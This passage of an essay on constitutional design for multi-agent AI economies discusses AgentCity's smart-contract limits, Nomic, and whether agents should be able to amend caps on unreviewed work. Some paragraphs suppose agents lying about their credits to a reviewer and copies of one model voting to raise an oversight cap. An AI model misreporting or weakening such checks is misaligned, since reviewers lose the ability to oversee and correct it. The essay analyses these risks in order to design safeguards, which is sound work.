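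*AgentCity* applies enforced limits to a whole economy. Its designers, Ruan and Zhang, write the rules as smart contracts, which are programs that run on a public blockchain. People write the foundational contracts, which no agent can change, and the agents write the contracts for particular jobs. Ruan and Zhang call this a separation of powers, in which agents make the operating rules, software carries them out, and people settle disputes and answer for the agents they own.

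People also set the numbers that govern the agents, such as the minimum quorum for a vote and the threshold for freezing suspect work. Agents set budgets, deadlines and quality standards. A cap on computing time could easily count as a budget under this division, so designers who wanted to protect it would have to put it in a foundational contract.

Ruan and Zhang state that unconstitutional legislation is "impossible, not merely punishable", because every proposal must first pass a compliance check. Their claim is plausible for a limit such as 100 hours, but much less plausible for a rule that needs interpretation, such as one that allows only useful work.

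Translating rules into code also involves judgement. In *AgentCity*, an agent called the Codifier turns what the others have agreed into a contract. The Codifier can't vote or own a stake in the economy, which removes one motive for distorting the rules, but it could still misunderstand them. Ruan and Zhang leave a full analysis of untrustworthy agents in such roles to later work.

The design is also untested. Ruan and Zhang describe a pre-registered experiment with 50 to 1,000 agents, but Rehm notes that they report no completed evaluation. No one yet knows, for example, whether people could settle disputes fast enough for a thousand agents.

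Even a simple numerical limit requires some interpretation. For example, the programmer has to decide whether an hour counts towards the cap if the processor sits idle while an agent waits for a reply, and the software then applies that choice every time. Suber warns players who automate the bookkeeping in *Nomic* that a program can easily end up making decisions that belong to the players, even in tasks as simple as computing scores.

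Rules that no program can check still depend on the agents being willing to follow them. Software can stop an agent from spending credits it doesn't have, but it can't so easily stop the agent from lying about how many it has. Putting the cap into code therefore doesn't make the agents report honestly to the reviewer.

A limit enforced by software isn't permanent, because whoever controls the software can change it. If five managers share that control and decide by simple majority, any three of them can raise the limit. The designers have then moved the amendment procedure from the agents to the managers, and the same considerations about quotas, agendas and vetoes apply to the managers.

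### How much power should the agents keep?

The strongest reason to let agents amend a rule is that designers can't foresee every situation, and the agents see the effects of a bad rule first. When the incentives in the token game changed, its fixed constitution became harmful, and the agents had no procedure for repealing it. Designers can learn even from a failed proposal that a rule no longer works.

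Suber objects to unchangeable rules in principle, arguing that they would be undemocratic constraints on liberty even if they protected democracy. That argument concerns citizens, and it applies to AI agents only if their consent matters in a similar way, which is far from settled.

Ruan and Zhang make the more practical argument that people comply better with rules they made themselves than with identical rules that others impose. The evidence they cite comes from experiments with people, and language models may behave differently. In the token game, for example, agents kept following an imposed constitution after it stopped helping them.

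However, a safeguard is most needed when the agents' judgement is wrong, and they would use that same judgement to decide whether to remove it. Suppose ten copies of one model underestimate the danger of unreviewed work. All ten may sincerely conclude that the cap on unreviewed work is too low. Their unanimous vote is little better evidence than a single agent's opinion, because they probably share the same mistake.

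Suber defends the hard-to-change rules in *Nomic* as "self-paternalism", a way for people to protect themselves from their own weak moments. Designers can't justify an imposed rule this way, because the agents never chose it. They have to appeal instead to the interests of the people it protects. If a rule protects only the agents, designers have much less reason to put it beyond the agents' vote.

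The choice also depends on which mistakes people can undo. A cap that is too low for a month only delays some work, but one that is too high may let the agents cause irreversible harm before the reviewer notices. That favours barring the agents from amending the cap. In the token game, the same reasoning favours letting the agents amend the contribution rule, because the group can correct a bad amendment at the next vote but would lose tokens for the rest of the game under a bad rule that nobody can amend.

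Designers can also fix part of a rule and leave the rest open. If a reviewer can check at most 140 hours of work a day, the software can enforce that as a ceiling and let the agents vote for any cap below it. The agents can correct a cap of 100 hours that proves too low, but even a unanimous vote can't raise the cap above 140. The designers may have misjudged the ceiling too, so they could give the agents the right to request a review, with a deadline by which the designers must reply.
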